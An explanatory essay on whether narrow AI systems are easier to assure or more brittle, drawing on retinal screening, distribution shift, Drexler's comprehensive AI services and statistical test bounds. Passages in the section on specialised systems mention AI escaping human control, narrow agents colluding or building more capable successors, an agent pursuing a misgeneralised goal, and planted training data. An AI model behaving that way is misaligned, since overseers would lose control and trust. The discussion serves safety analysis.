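# Whether narrow training makes AI systems easier to assure or more brittle

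## What is a narrow AI service, and what does it take to assure one?

A narrow AI service is an AI system offered for one bounded task, such as reading chest X-rays or flagging suspicious card payments. General-purpose AI, by contrast, includes chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks and do not specialise in one function or domain. Some researchers have proposed building advanced AI as many bounded services, partly because a bounded system is easier to test. Others point to a long record of models that learned from narrow data, scored well in the laboratory and then failed when conditions changed.

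Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) ties that confidence to a defined scope and to the system's whole life. Both conditions matter because confidence in a service used in a clinic, for example, may be justified at launch but not after the clinic changes its equipment.

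### A retinal screening service

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) reports that this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, affects more than 100 million people and is a leading cause of preventable blindness. A clinic for people with diabetes might photograph every patient's retina with its only camera and have eye specialists grade several thousand of the photographs. A developer then uses the graded photographs to build a service that gives one of two answers: refer the patient to a specialist, or screen again next year.

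This hypothetical clinic's situation is common. Most algorithms for this disease were developed using images from particular populations and camera systems, according to *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*.

The training distribution is the range and frequency of situations in the data the model learned from. In this example, the data covers the clinic's patients, in their usual proportions of healthy and diseased, as this camera records them. The deployment distribution is the range and frequency of situations that arise when the service is in use. The two may be nearly identical on the first morning.

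To find out how well the model works, the developer sets some of the graded photographs aside. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The developer fits the model's parameters on a training set, uses a validation set to monitor progress and stop before the model just memorises its examples, and leaves a test set untouched until training is over. The score on this held-out test is a good estimate of performance on new patients, provided they resemble those in the original photographs.

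Castro and his co-authors describe two ways that proviso can fail. Developers often reuse the same test set over many rounds of improvement, so information from it leaks into the model and the score drifts upwards. Clinical data after deployment also often differ from the development data, and they arrive without correct answers attached, which makes the decline in performance hard to notice. For example, no error message appears when the service wrongly sends a patient home for a year.

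### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution used to train or test a system and the one it encounters in use. In *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) sort shifts by which part of the relation between a photograph *x* and its correct answer *y* has changed.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, so *p(x)* is different, but the correct answer for any given input, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. For example, the clinic might replace its camera, so that its photographs differ in colour, sharpness and framing even though its patients are no sicker than before. Tang measured something close to this with images from three Brazilian eye centres, training classifiers on photographs from a Canon camera and testing them on photographs from a Nikon. The score is the area under the receiver operating characteristic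 curve (AUROC), the probability that a classifier ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For detecting diabetic retinopathy, the score was about the same on both cameras (0.940 on Canon, 0.946 on Nikon). For detecting haemorrhage, it fell from 0.804 to 0.569, though both figures have wide margins of error.

One result in Tang's full tables bears directly on the held-out test. The method that graded retinopathy severity best on Canon images was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. It scored 0.692 on an agreement scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, but only 0.527 on Nikon images. A support vector machine, another standard method, scored 0.662 on Canon images and 0.716 on Nikon images. The difference between the two methods was well within the margin of error on Canon images, but not on Nikon images. A developer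 with only Canon photographs would have had a slight reason to choose gradient boosting, and no way of knowing that it was the worse model for Nikon images.

A new camera can change *p(y|x)* as well as *p(x)*, so it is not always a pure case of covariate shift. For example, a dark speck that meant a haemorrhage on the old camera might often be a blemish on the new one. Castro and colleagues therefore use a separate term, acquisition shift, for changes of scanner or protocol, where the anatomy is the same but the process that turns it into an image is different.

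In label shift, the frequency of the answers, *p(y)*, changes, while diseased and healthy eyes look the same as before. *Validating automated eye disease screening AI algorithm in community and in-hospital scenarios* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) treats hospital and community screening as two extremes of this shift, since most people examined in a hospital are there for follow-up or because a doctor already suspects disease. Suppose the service catches 90% of diseased eyes and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 hospital patients, 300 of them diseased, it flags 270 true cases and 70 false ones, so about four in five referrals are right. Among 1,000 people in a community hall, 30 of them diseased, the same model flags 27 true cases and 97 false ones, so only about one in five is right. Castro and his co-authors explain that if the developer knows the new frequency of disease,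 reweighting the examples can remove the bias.

Concept shift is a change in *p(y|x)*, the relation between the image and the correct answer. Specialists commonly grade retinopathy on a five-step scale from 0 to 4 and refer patients from grade 2 upwards. Suppose a health authority decides to refer grade 1 patients too, instead of screening them again the next year. A model that perfectly reproduces the old standard is now wrong about every grade 1 patient, even though the photographs are the same. It will still get a perfect score on the old held-out test, because the test's labels follow the old standard. Castro and colleagues see no clear general remedy and expect that specialists may have to relabel some of the data by hand.

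Terminology varies across the field. *From Retinal Pixels to Patients* (2025), a survey of retinopathy screening, uses "label shift" for a change in grading rules and "prior shift" for a change in how common the disease is.

In practice, these shifts tend to occur together. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a grader on one public collection of retinal photographs and tested it, unaltered, on 1,744 photographs from another. The grader caught 92.7% of the patients who needed referral in its home test set, but only 35.0% in the outside set. It was also slightly better at clearing healthy patients in the outside set, which suggests that its threshold for calling disease was wrong for the new photographs. But re-estimating the thresholds using correct answers from the new collection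 recovered only a modest part of the loss, so the grader was also worse at telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. The researchers could not separate the effect of the images from that of different grading protocols. The training photographs came from several clinics and many devices, so the loss cannot be put down to training on a single camera.

Failure of this kind is common but not inevitable. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports a system that performed uniformly across various cameras. *Translational Applications of Retinal Biomarkers*, a review, cites another that scored between 0.889 and 0.983 on ten outside datasets, using a measure equivalent to Tang's AUROC.

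### Operating conditions and the safety case

No system works everywhere, so engineers specify the operating conditions in which theirs is supposed to work. For automated vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain. The standard definition, quoted in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), covers restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as features of traffic and road. The European aviation regulator has adapted the idea to any machine-learning component. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes extending it to AI systems in general, arguing that most assessments audit a system's general properties and ignore the setting in which it will run.

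The conditions for the retinal service might be that the patient is an adult with diabetes, the camera is a specified model, the operator is trained, and the photographs pass a quality check. Such a list is easy to write and enforce, but it is incomplete. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains that engineers mostly turn to machine learning where they cannot fully specify the domain. They can set limits on weather, speed, or the make of a camera, but they cannot describe in words which arrangements of pixels the model will handle.

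A case can fall within the operating conditions but outside the training distribution, or the reverse. For example, an adult with diabetes, photographed on the right camera by a trained operator, may have a rare second eye disease that never appeared in the training data. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) therefore distinguishes "in-domain" inputs from "in-distribution" ones. A model can also fail to learn something that was in its training data. In an example from *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), developers tune a driving model for the best overall score, but the resulting model has never learned a particular traffic sign.

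A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The most often quoted definition, which *Safe AI* (2022) repeats, specifies both a given application and "a given operating environment", so a safety case cannot be made for a model in the abstract. For the clinic, the claim might be that the service misses no more than a certain share of patients who need referral. The held-out test is evidence for this claim, but the argument also assumes that next year's patients, cameras and grading rules will be like those in the test set, which the test cannot show.

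### Four things called narrow

Calling a system narrow can refer to the task it performs, the data it learned from, the knowledge and abilities inside the model, or the conditions in which it operates. The original retinal service is narrow in all four ways, which makes it a natural but misleading example of a narrow system. With small changes, it would be narrow in some of these ways but not others.

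| System | Task | Training data | Knowledge and abilities | Operating conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal model from one clinic, used in that clinic | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| The same model in mobile vans with assorted cameras | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Broad |
| General image-and-text model that may answer only "refer" or "screen again", used in the clinic | Narrow | Broad | Broad | Narrow |
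| Self-driving car | Narrow | Broad within driving | Mostly driving | Broad |

The van service is a specialist model (one trained only or almost only on data for its own task) in varied use. The clinic's general model is a broadly pretrained model (one trained first on large and varied data) in bounded use. Nobody in the waiting room could tell it from the specialist model. Although the clinic doesn't use it for these tasks, it can still write computer code and discuss medieval history.

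Official reports do not distinguish the four either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls self-driving cars narrow systems. Their task is narrow, but they drive on streets where conditions vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict the structure of diverse classes of molecules as general-purpose because developers can adapt them to many tasks, even though their data come from one area of science.

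Many real systems are also narrow at one stage of training and broad at another, so whether their training counts as narrow depends on the stage. The network underneath Tang's classifiers began as DINOv2, a general image model. Its developers then trained it further on 75,000 retinal photographs, and Tang fitted small classifiers on top of it using only Canon images.

### The two claims

With these distinctions it is possible to say what the two sides are asserting.

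The testability claim is that, for a given amount of testing, evaluators can predict a system's behaviour more confidently if it has a bounded task and stated operating conditions than if it is open to any request in any setting. The plainest support for this claim is the difficulty of testing general-purpose systems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it intractable to test such a system exhaustively in all relevant contexts. Its example is that people speak thousands of languages, and a safeguard that works in one may fail in another. This shows that breadth of use makes testing hard, but not how much easier a given degree of narrowness makes it. Even one bounded task can contain an enormous number of situations.

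A model is brittle if a small or ordinary change in conditions causes a large loss of performance. The brittleness claim is that a model with narrow training data loses more performance than a broadly pretrained one after the same change. Yang and colleagues cite one benchmark of language tasks that fits this pattern. Models fine-tuned (trained further) on the full data for a task did better on familiar material than large models given only a few worked examples in the prompt, but worse on unfamiliar material.

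These claims can both be true. The testability claim is about how much an evaluator can know about a system's behaviour within its task and operating conditions. The brittleness claim is about how well a model performs when conditions change, given the data it was trained on. A system can be thoroughly understood but fragile, or robust overall but hard to vouch for in a particular case.

A line of arithmetic shows where they meet. Let *q* be the share of cases in use that fall outside the conditions of the test, and let *e*(in) and *e*(out) be the error rates inside and outside those conditions. The overall error rate is then

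(1 − *q*) × *e*(in) + *q* × *e*(out).

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a specialist errs in 1% of cases inside the tested conditions and 30% outside, while a broadly pretrained model errs in 2% and 8%. The specialist makes fewer errors overall only if *q* is below about 4.3%. An ordinary held-out test measures only *e*(in). The value of *q* depends on the clinic rather than the model: how often it changes cameras, whom it invites for screening, and whether anything stops an unsuitable photograph from reaching the model.

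Weighing the two claims therefore requires comparing a specialist and a broadly pretrained model on the same task, under the same operating conditions and with the same testing effort, before and after the same change. Researchers would need error rates from both stages, the uncertainty in each rate, and an estimate of how often such changes happen in practice. They would also have to look at which errors occur, since a missed case of retinopathy can lead to loss of sight, which is far worse than losing an afternoon to a needless referral.

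Both retinal studies described above measured a fall in performance, but neither ran the same test on a model with broader or narrower pretraining. Tang's classifiers all used the same pretrained network, and the grader that Boumeshed and colleagues tested started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The studies therefore don't show whether a different breadth of training would have made the fall larger or smaller.

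## Why do proposals for comprehensive AI services expect narrow components to be safer?

*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report by the engineer Eric Drexler at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, is the best-known proposal for building advanced AI out of bounded services. It describes "comprehensive AI services", a collection of systems that each perform their own task and together can do everything a self-improving, general-purpose agent could. Drexler was responding to a common expectation that the most powerful AI would be a single agent of that kind. Developing new services is one of the tasks in the collection, so it can grow without any one system being good at everything.

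Drexler makes the case for the safety of the components over several chapters. It comes down to six premises:

1. Practical tasks are bounded in scope and duration, or developers can bound them. A translation system only has to translate the sentence in front of it.
2. Abilities unrelated to the task cost memory, training time and computation. Developers who count these costs will end up with systems that lack such abilities.
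3. A system cannot use information that was absent from both its training and its inputs. It can infer some things it was never told, but only within limits. For example, no system could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language.
4. It follows that abilities far from the task will be "reliably absent", even if the exact edge of a system's competence is fuzzy. A vision system will not prove theorems.
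5. Developers can train and test each component well, and make it generalise within its domain.
6. Developers can combine such components to perform tasks of any breadth.

Most of this argument concerns what a component will be unable to do. Only the premise about training and testing concerns how well it does its own job, and that premise has the least support. Drexler mentions good testing and good generalisation in one sentence, as opportunities that separate components offer. A component can get worse at its job without gaining other abilities. For example, a new camera may make the clinic's retinal model less accurate, but the model still won't be able to write computer code.

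The premise about resource use also has conditions. Drexler illustrates it with vehicles: a race car cannot carry a load of passengers, and a bus will never set a land speed record. Drexler expects the same trade-off in AI when the objective is bounded and developers penalise both resource use and unwanted side effects. Developers could set the penalty on resource use above the market price of computation to discourage planning that the task does not require. Even then, an ability can survive if it uses almost no resources or helps with the main task.

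For many learned abilities, broader training may not reduce performance and may even improve it, which would leave little reason to expect developers to keep systems narrow. One of Drexler's own examples points this way. Google trained a single translation network on 12 language pairs. It had no more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) than the single-pair version, 278 million, and came reasonably close to the best single-pair systems. Later multilingual models improved on the earlier single-pair results.

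### Narrow tasks, broadly trained components

Drexler advises against training each component only on data from its own application. He warns that a model trained only on roads may fail to anticipate children chasing balls, which are rare on roads but common on playgrounds. He recommends learning components in depth and "with cross-task generality", outside any one application. For example, a component with the narrow task of predicting how people move could learn from broad data collected in playgrounds, pavements and shopping centres, and then be used in a car.

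Drexler uses machine translation to show that a narrow task can require broad knowledge. A translation system only has to turn text into text, but doing this well for any text requires knowledge of sport, technical subjects, cultural references and human motives. Drexler therefore distinguishes between restricting what a system knows and training it for a single task. Translation systems are limited in the second way, and he leaves open how many other tasks would work the same way.

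Drexler expects the borders between specialised modules to be soft, because a module for translating chemistry textbooks would benefit from access to models trained on mathematics. Developers would draw those borders to improve performance, not to restrict what any part can do. An evaluator would therefore have no clear point at which to stop testing, which makes it harder to rule out abilities far from a module's intended task.

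Drexler also proposes pooling experience to deal with rare events. Suppose *N* copies of a system do similar work, and developers fix the cause of each new error in every copy as soon as it occurs in one. The chance that any particular copy suffers a given error is then at most 1/*N*, or 0.1% for a service running in 1,000 clinics. Pooling also broadens the training data, since 1,000 clinics have more kinds of camera and patient than one. But somebody has to notice the error first, and a wrongly cleared patient is harder to notice than a car crash.

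### The argument after large language models

Drexler's report came out a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years later, objects that the report neglected foundation models (broadly pretrained models) and gave the impression, perhaps unintentionally, that developers would train a new model from scratch for every task in the economy. This is a fair objection to the report's picture of development, but the passages on playgrounds and translation show that Drexler already expected components to need broad knowledge.

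In 2023 Drexler revisited the argument and accepted that the technology had taken an unexpected form. The report had envisioned specialised systems behind specialised services, but a single general model could now translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler thought general models could still lead to specialised services, because developers could fit one to a particular role with further training or instructions, making it cheaper and more reliable. "Generality facilitates specialization," Drexler wrote, while describing the resulting task focus as flawed but bounded. Drexler also conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than the report had suggested.

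The revision keeps the services narrow but loses one of the original reasons for trusting them. Google's translation network learned from a wide range of text, but it learned only to translate. Further training, instructions and the surrounding software keep a general model to translation. Like the clinic's general model, it has other abilities that go unused. Experiments are needed to determine how far fine-tuning removes them.

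The economics have changed too. Off-task abilities are a waste for a developer who builds a system for one task, but not for one who trains a single model and sells it for thousands of tasks, because the training cost is spread across all of them. Drexler's 2019 report listed this cost spreading as an advantage of machine learning over human learning.

Drexler's *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025) argues that costs will nevertheless favour specialists. Training compute grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, and developers increase the data in proportion to the parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size. A model one-tenth the size therefore takes about one-hundredth as much compute to train. A developer could train 100 models with 50 billion parameters each, or 10,000 with 5 billion, using the compute needed for one model with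 500 billion. Together, the smaller models would have 10 to 100 times the large model's capacity for storing information.

That figure probably overstates the gain, because much of the capacity would store duplicate knowledge. Drexler describes knowledge as a compact core of general principles surrounded by specialised domains, and many of the 10,000 models would need their own copy of the core. Experts would also have to choose training data for each model, evaluate its outputs and learn its limitations. Drexler acknowledges this extra work, but expects AI assistance to reduce it and notes that fine-tuning an existing model avoids some of it.

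In this newer picture, large general models remain as coordinators that pass work to specialists. Drexler argues that developers can isolate, monitor and constrain critical abilities inside separate modules. They can also limit what the coordinator knows by filtering its training data, and give it selective access to outside resources instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives filtering some support. It calls changes to pretraining data a powerful way to control what models can do, but warns that experiments with them can be expensive and error-prone. Drexler also points out that judging components one at a time has a weakness, because a coordinator with minimal abilities of its own could still direct enormous AI resources.

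### Other arguments for specialised systems

Three works from 2025 reach conclusions close to Drexler's, but they rely on different kinds of narrowness.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, count a system as general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks. By this definition, a system with trillions of parameters is specialised if it offers only a few services, so most of their case depends only on the task being narrow. Engineers can test a module with one job separately and deny it any access the job does not require. A model that reads retinal photographs does not need the internet or a webcam, so a hacker who takes control of it gains little. Their example of a well-studied module is SHA-256, a function that turns any file into a short fingerprint. Its single purpose made it easier for cryptographers to examine, which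 they have done for decades.

However, the comparison with SHA-256 makes machine learning look easier to check than it is. SHA-256 has an exact definition, so anyone can check whether an output is correct. El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that learned systems do not lend themselves to such definitions, and that translation and e-mail drafting, though narrow tasks, are extremely hard to specify.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also make a security argument, which does depend on narrow training data. Large collections from the web include dubious sources, and the more varied the data, the harder it is to find examples that an attacker has planted. They also consider a statistical result that favours breadth, Stein's paradox. When someone estimates three or more separate quantities from noisy data, a method that combines the data can have a lower expected total squared error than separate estimates,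 whatever the true values are and even if the quantities are unrelated. The guarantee covers only the total, so the estimate for any one quantity may get worse. They reply that combining data may take much more computation, and that the result assumes all the data is safe to learn from.

Advocates of comprehensive AI services accept that specialisation can go too far. They borrow the biological term "hypertelia", which describes organs so large that they hinder the animal, such as antlers too heavy for a deer. Tools fitted too closely to one setting can similarly stop working outside it, which is the brittleness claim. The advocates also ask whether anyone would give a general practitioner more freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist. But ophthalmologists go to medical school before they specialise, so the analogy fits a broadly trained specialist better than a narrowly trained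 one.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that an AI system needs three things to pose a danger of escaping human control: intelligence (including knowledge), the ability to act on the world, and goals of its own. Removing any one of them would prevent most such risks. A system that predicts protein structures or detects cancer may outperform every human at its task, but it is unlikely to have the general knowledge it would need to escape. This argument depends on the system's knowledge and abilities being narrow. It doesn't show that the system is reliable, because a cancer detector that misses half of all tumours would be just as unlikely to escape as an accurate one.

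Bengio and colleagues write that leading AI systems are general because learning systems benefit greatly from a wide variety of tasks and subjects. Connections between subjects allow them to reason by analogy. This conflicts with the idea that off-task learning is merely a drawback. To get around this, the researchers propose that a safe general system without goals produce training data for a narrow one. Developers would choose the subject so that the narrow system never became expert in persuasion or hacking. Bengio and colleagues believe this could provide strong assurance that the narrow system could not escape on its own, but they warn that narrow agents with complementary skills might collude, and that one might find a way to create a more capable version of itself.

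They argue that limited training data can also give a system the wrong goal. They cite an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Such an agent has few abilities to misuse, but it still competently pursues the wrong goal within its narrow domain.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and recommends building "Tool AI" that avoids this combination. It proposes strict liability for developers of the most dangerous systems, which would make them responsible for harm even if nobody could prove fault. Developers could avoid this liability with a safety case showing that a system is, for example, weak, narrow or passive. Narrowness would not always be enough, because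 Aguirre would apply stricter rules to an expert virology system even if it were narrow and passive.

Aguirre admits that narrow systems may handle unusual cases poorly. Aguirre thinks a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough for the road, even though driving looks like a narrow task. One suggested compromise is to spend about half of the computing budget on general pretraining and the rest on a narrower range of tasks. General intelligence near the human level would then support superhuman skill in a few areas.

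This design is attractive for reliability, but it gives up much of the protection that Bengio and colleagues see in narrow knowledge. A system with near-human general intelligence may know a lot about persuasion and computer security, so its safety would have to come from limits on its goals, autonomy and permitted actions. An evaluator would need evidence that those limits hold.

### Testing the premises

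One of Drexler's premises, that a system cannot use information it never received, is close to a logical truth, but it is uncertain how much a system can infer from the information it does have. Whether a task is bounded is partly a design decision. Drexler's remaining premises are empirical, as is the claim by Bengio and colleagues about escape.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
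| Most practical tasks can be bounded | A survey of the work people give to AI systems, showing how much of it has a clear end and limited side effects |
| Withheld information stays out of reach | Attempts to get a model to reconstruct a subject that developers removed from its training data |
| Unrelated abilities are costly enough to disappear | A comparison of models with equal budgets, some trained on one task and others on many, all scored on that one task |
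| Abilities far from the task are reliably absent | Tests of a specialised system for abilities it should lack, both as delivered and after a little further training |
| Components can be well tested and generalise within their domain | Equal-effort comparisons of specialist and broadly pretrained models, before and after a change in conditions |
| Combined components can perform broad tasks reliably | Error rates for the whole system, compared with predictions from tests of its parts |
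| Narrow systems lack the knowledge to escape control | Tests of narrow agents for hacking, persuasion and self-copying, alone and in groups with complementary skills |

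## How much testing does a narrower task save?

Suppose the clinic's developer wants to show that the retinal service almost never clears a patient who needs urgent treatment. The developer runs the finished service on *n* new cases and finds no such mistake. The true failure rate could still be above zero, but a short calculation limits how high it could plausibly be.

If the true rate is *p*, a single case passes with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent cases all pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

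(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

A clean run of 30,000 cases therefore bounds the failure rate at 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. But to have a good chance of passing, the service must have a much lower true failure rate. If its true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, it would have only a 5% chance of a clean run. For a 90% chance, the true rate would have to be about 1 in 285,000. A single failure among the 30,000 cases raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

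### One bound or twenty

If the 30,000 cases are a random sample of the service's actual use, the bound does not depend on how varied they are. It is the same whether they come from one camera or a hundred. A narrower task therefore saves no testing if the only aim is to bound the average failure rate and such a sample is available.

But an average can hide a condition in which the service does badly. Suppose the service will be used with four camera models and five groups of patients, making twenty conditions. If 30,000 tests are spread evenly, each condition gets 1,500, which is enough to bound its failure rate only at 1 in 500. Bounding every condition at 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 tests in each, or 600,000 in total. The twenty bounds then hold jointly, because a service that fails more often than 1 in 10,000 in even one condition has less than a 5% chance of passing all the tests. Drug-safety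 specialists also apply the rule to subgroups, such as patients of a particular age or gender, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

A clinic that limits the service to one of the twenty conditions therefore needs one-twentieth of the testing. The saving can be far larger, because each further distinction multiplies the number of conditions. If photographs taken with and without pupil-widening drops need separate bounds, there are forty conditions and 1.2 million tests. Bounding the failure rate of a single chatbot safeguard in each of 1,000 languages would take 30 million tests.

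Rare diseases create a similar problem even within one condition. If 3% of patients have the disease, 30,000 photographs include only 900 diseased patients. If the service detects the disease in all 900, we can conclude that it misses at most 1 in 300 diseased patients.

### Independent cases, a frozen model and reliable answers

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, list the conditions that the international safety standard IEC 61508 sets for this kind of test. The mix of test cases must match the mix in use, the runs must be independent, the testers must have an adequate way of detecting failures, and there must be more than 100 tests and no failures.

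Bishop and Povyakalo consider nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when, for example, its temperature or pressure leaves the safe range. These systems suit the method well because operators normally reset them after each shutdown, so every test can start from the same state, and because the correct response to a simulated emergency is always to shut down. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, testers put the computer-based protection system through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 emergencies. Supporting that claim at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 tests without a failure.

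The retinal service suits it less well, because 30,000 photographs may contain far fewer than 30,000 independent cases. A patient's two eyes tend to be alike, and a smudged lens can spoil a whole morning's photographs. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, face the same difficulty with software that repeatedly decides whether a self-driving car should brake or carry on, and they call independence "only approximate, at best". *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) offers a partial remedy, a bound that allows for an assessor's doubts about independence.

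The model must also stay the same. When a nuclear protection system fails a test, its developers have to correct the software and restart their count from zero. The clinic would also have to restart its count after retraining its model, or after the supplier of a hosted model updated it.

Finally, the test needs correct answers to compare against, and to support a bound of 1 in 10,000, these reference grades must be extremely accurate. If specialists misgraded 1% of the 30,000 photographs, 300 would have the wrong grade, and any of those that the model misgraded in the same way would count as a success.

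The records also need to separate false alarms from missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad show that a log which counts both simply as failures can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even if the assessor tries to use it cautiously. In the clinic, such a log would count needless referrals and missed disease together.

### When use differs from testing

The condition that testing must match use is the hardest to satisfy, because of the distribution shifts described earlier. We can relax this condition and calculate how the bound changes.

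Sort the cases into kinds, for example by camera and patient group. Let kind *i* make up a share *t*ᵢ of the tests and *u*ᵢ of the cases in use, and suppose it fails at the same rate *f*ᵢ in both. The failure rate on the test mix, *e*(in), is the sum of *t*ᵢ*f*ᵢ, and the rate in use is the sum of *u*ᵢ*f*ᵢ. If no tested kind is more than *W* times as common in use as in testing, then *u*ᵢ is at most *W* × *t*ᵢ, and all the tested kinds together contribute at most *W* × *e*(in). For kinds that nobody tested, the only certain limit on *f*ᵢ is 100%, so they contribute at most their share of use, *q*. Therefore:

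failure rate in use ≤ *W* × *e*(in) + *q*.

Suppose the clinic starts visiting care homes. Patients with cataracts, which blur the photographs, made up 1% of the test cases but are 10% of the cases in use, so *W* is 10. Another 1% of patients are photographed with an untested spare camera, so *q* is 1%. The original bound of 0.01% becomes 10 × 0.01% + 1%, or 1.1%, and more than nine-tenths of that comes from the spare camera.

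More testing of familiar cases barely lowers the bound. Going from 30,000 clean tests to 3 million lowers it only from 1.1% to 1.001%. Adding 30 clean tests with the spare camera lowers it to about 0.1%. Those 30 tests bound the camera's own failure rate at only 10%, but the camera takes just 1% of the photographs. An input gate that rejected the spare camera's photographs would also remove the 1% term.

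Bishop and Povyakalo work through an example in which every kind of emergency is tested. Testers run 3,000 simulated emergencies of five kinds without a failure, which gives a 95% confidence bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, are of the rarest kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real emergencies, it is 51 times as common in use as in testing. The simple formula then raises the bound to 5.1%, and an exact calculation gives 4.0%. Adding 300 tests of the rare kind without a failure would have kept the bound to about 0.22%. Adding 300 of every kind would have kept it at 0.1%, even if the share of any one kind rose by ten percentage points.

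The formula assumes that the model fails on each kind of case as often in use as in testing, which stops being true if a health authority changes the grading rules. It also takes *W* and *q* as given, though both depend on the clinic rather than the model.

### The same bound for a broadly pretrained model

The saving comes from narrow use rather than narrow training, because none of the quantities in these formulas describes the model's training data. If the clinic's general image-and-text model may answer only "refer" or "screen again" and passes the same 30,000 tests, it has the same bound of 1 in 10,000 as the specialist. Their bounds after a shift are also the same. A specialist released into all twenty conditions needs 600,000 tests, however narrow its training data was.

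Training affects both whether a model passes the tests and how often it fails in untested cases. The formula assumes that every untested case fails. In the earlier invented example, the specialist failed in 30% of cases outside the tested conditions and the broadly pretrained model failed in 8%. If 1% of cases were untested, they would add 0.3 percentage points to the specialist's failure rate and 0.08 to the other model's. A developer who knows only that a model passed every test on familiar cases can't tell which of these situations applies.

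Test cases must be new to the model, and narrow training can make this easier to verify. A developer who trained the model only on the clinic's own files can check patient by patient. If the model was trained on a large collection from the web, its training data may already include a public set of retinal photographs and their grades. The clinic can largely avoid this problem by testing on photographs taken after training ended.

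### Proofs about small networks

Some narrow tasks need only a small model with few inputs. Engineers can then sometimes prove that the model obeys a rule for every input in a region, instead of testing a sample.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu originally used a table to turn sensor readings into advice, but the table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified aircraft hardware. Researchers replaced it with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five options, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side.

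An earlier certification method used 1.5 million simulated encounters. If the encounters were independent and none produced a failure, the rule of three would put the failure rate at no more than 2 in a million for encounters like those in the simulator. But the inputs vary continuously, so a dangerous error could lie between the tested points.

The proof relies on the simplicity of the networks. Each has 300 internal units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero. For any one combination of these two states across the units, the outputs are a linear function of the inputs, and a standard method can determine whether any input in the region breaks the rule. But there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits. To avoid trying them all, the Reluplex algorithm searches for an input that breaks the rule while temporarily allowing some units' outputs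 not to match their inputs, then repairs these mismatches one by one. It checks a unit's two states separately only when the repairs keep failing. Often, doing this for about a tenth of the units was enough to determine the states of all the others. If the search runs out of possibilities without finding a violation, the rule holds throughout the region.

Katz and colleagues checked ten rules of this kind, some on many networks and some on only one:

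| Rule | Proved | Violated | No answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores within a set limit | 41 networks | 0 | 4 |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scored advice | 1 network | 35 | 0 |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two rules) | 42 networks for each rule | 0 | 0 |
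| Advice is consistent within a particular region (six rules, each checked on one network) | 4 rules | 1 | 1 |

The 35 violations were due to a problem with the rule. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep recommending a turn when the other aircraft is already far away, which the researchers judged acceptable. The violation in the last row was a real error, because the network's output for that input differed from the original table. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

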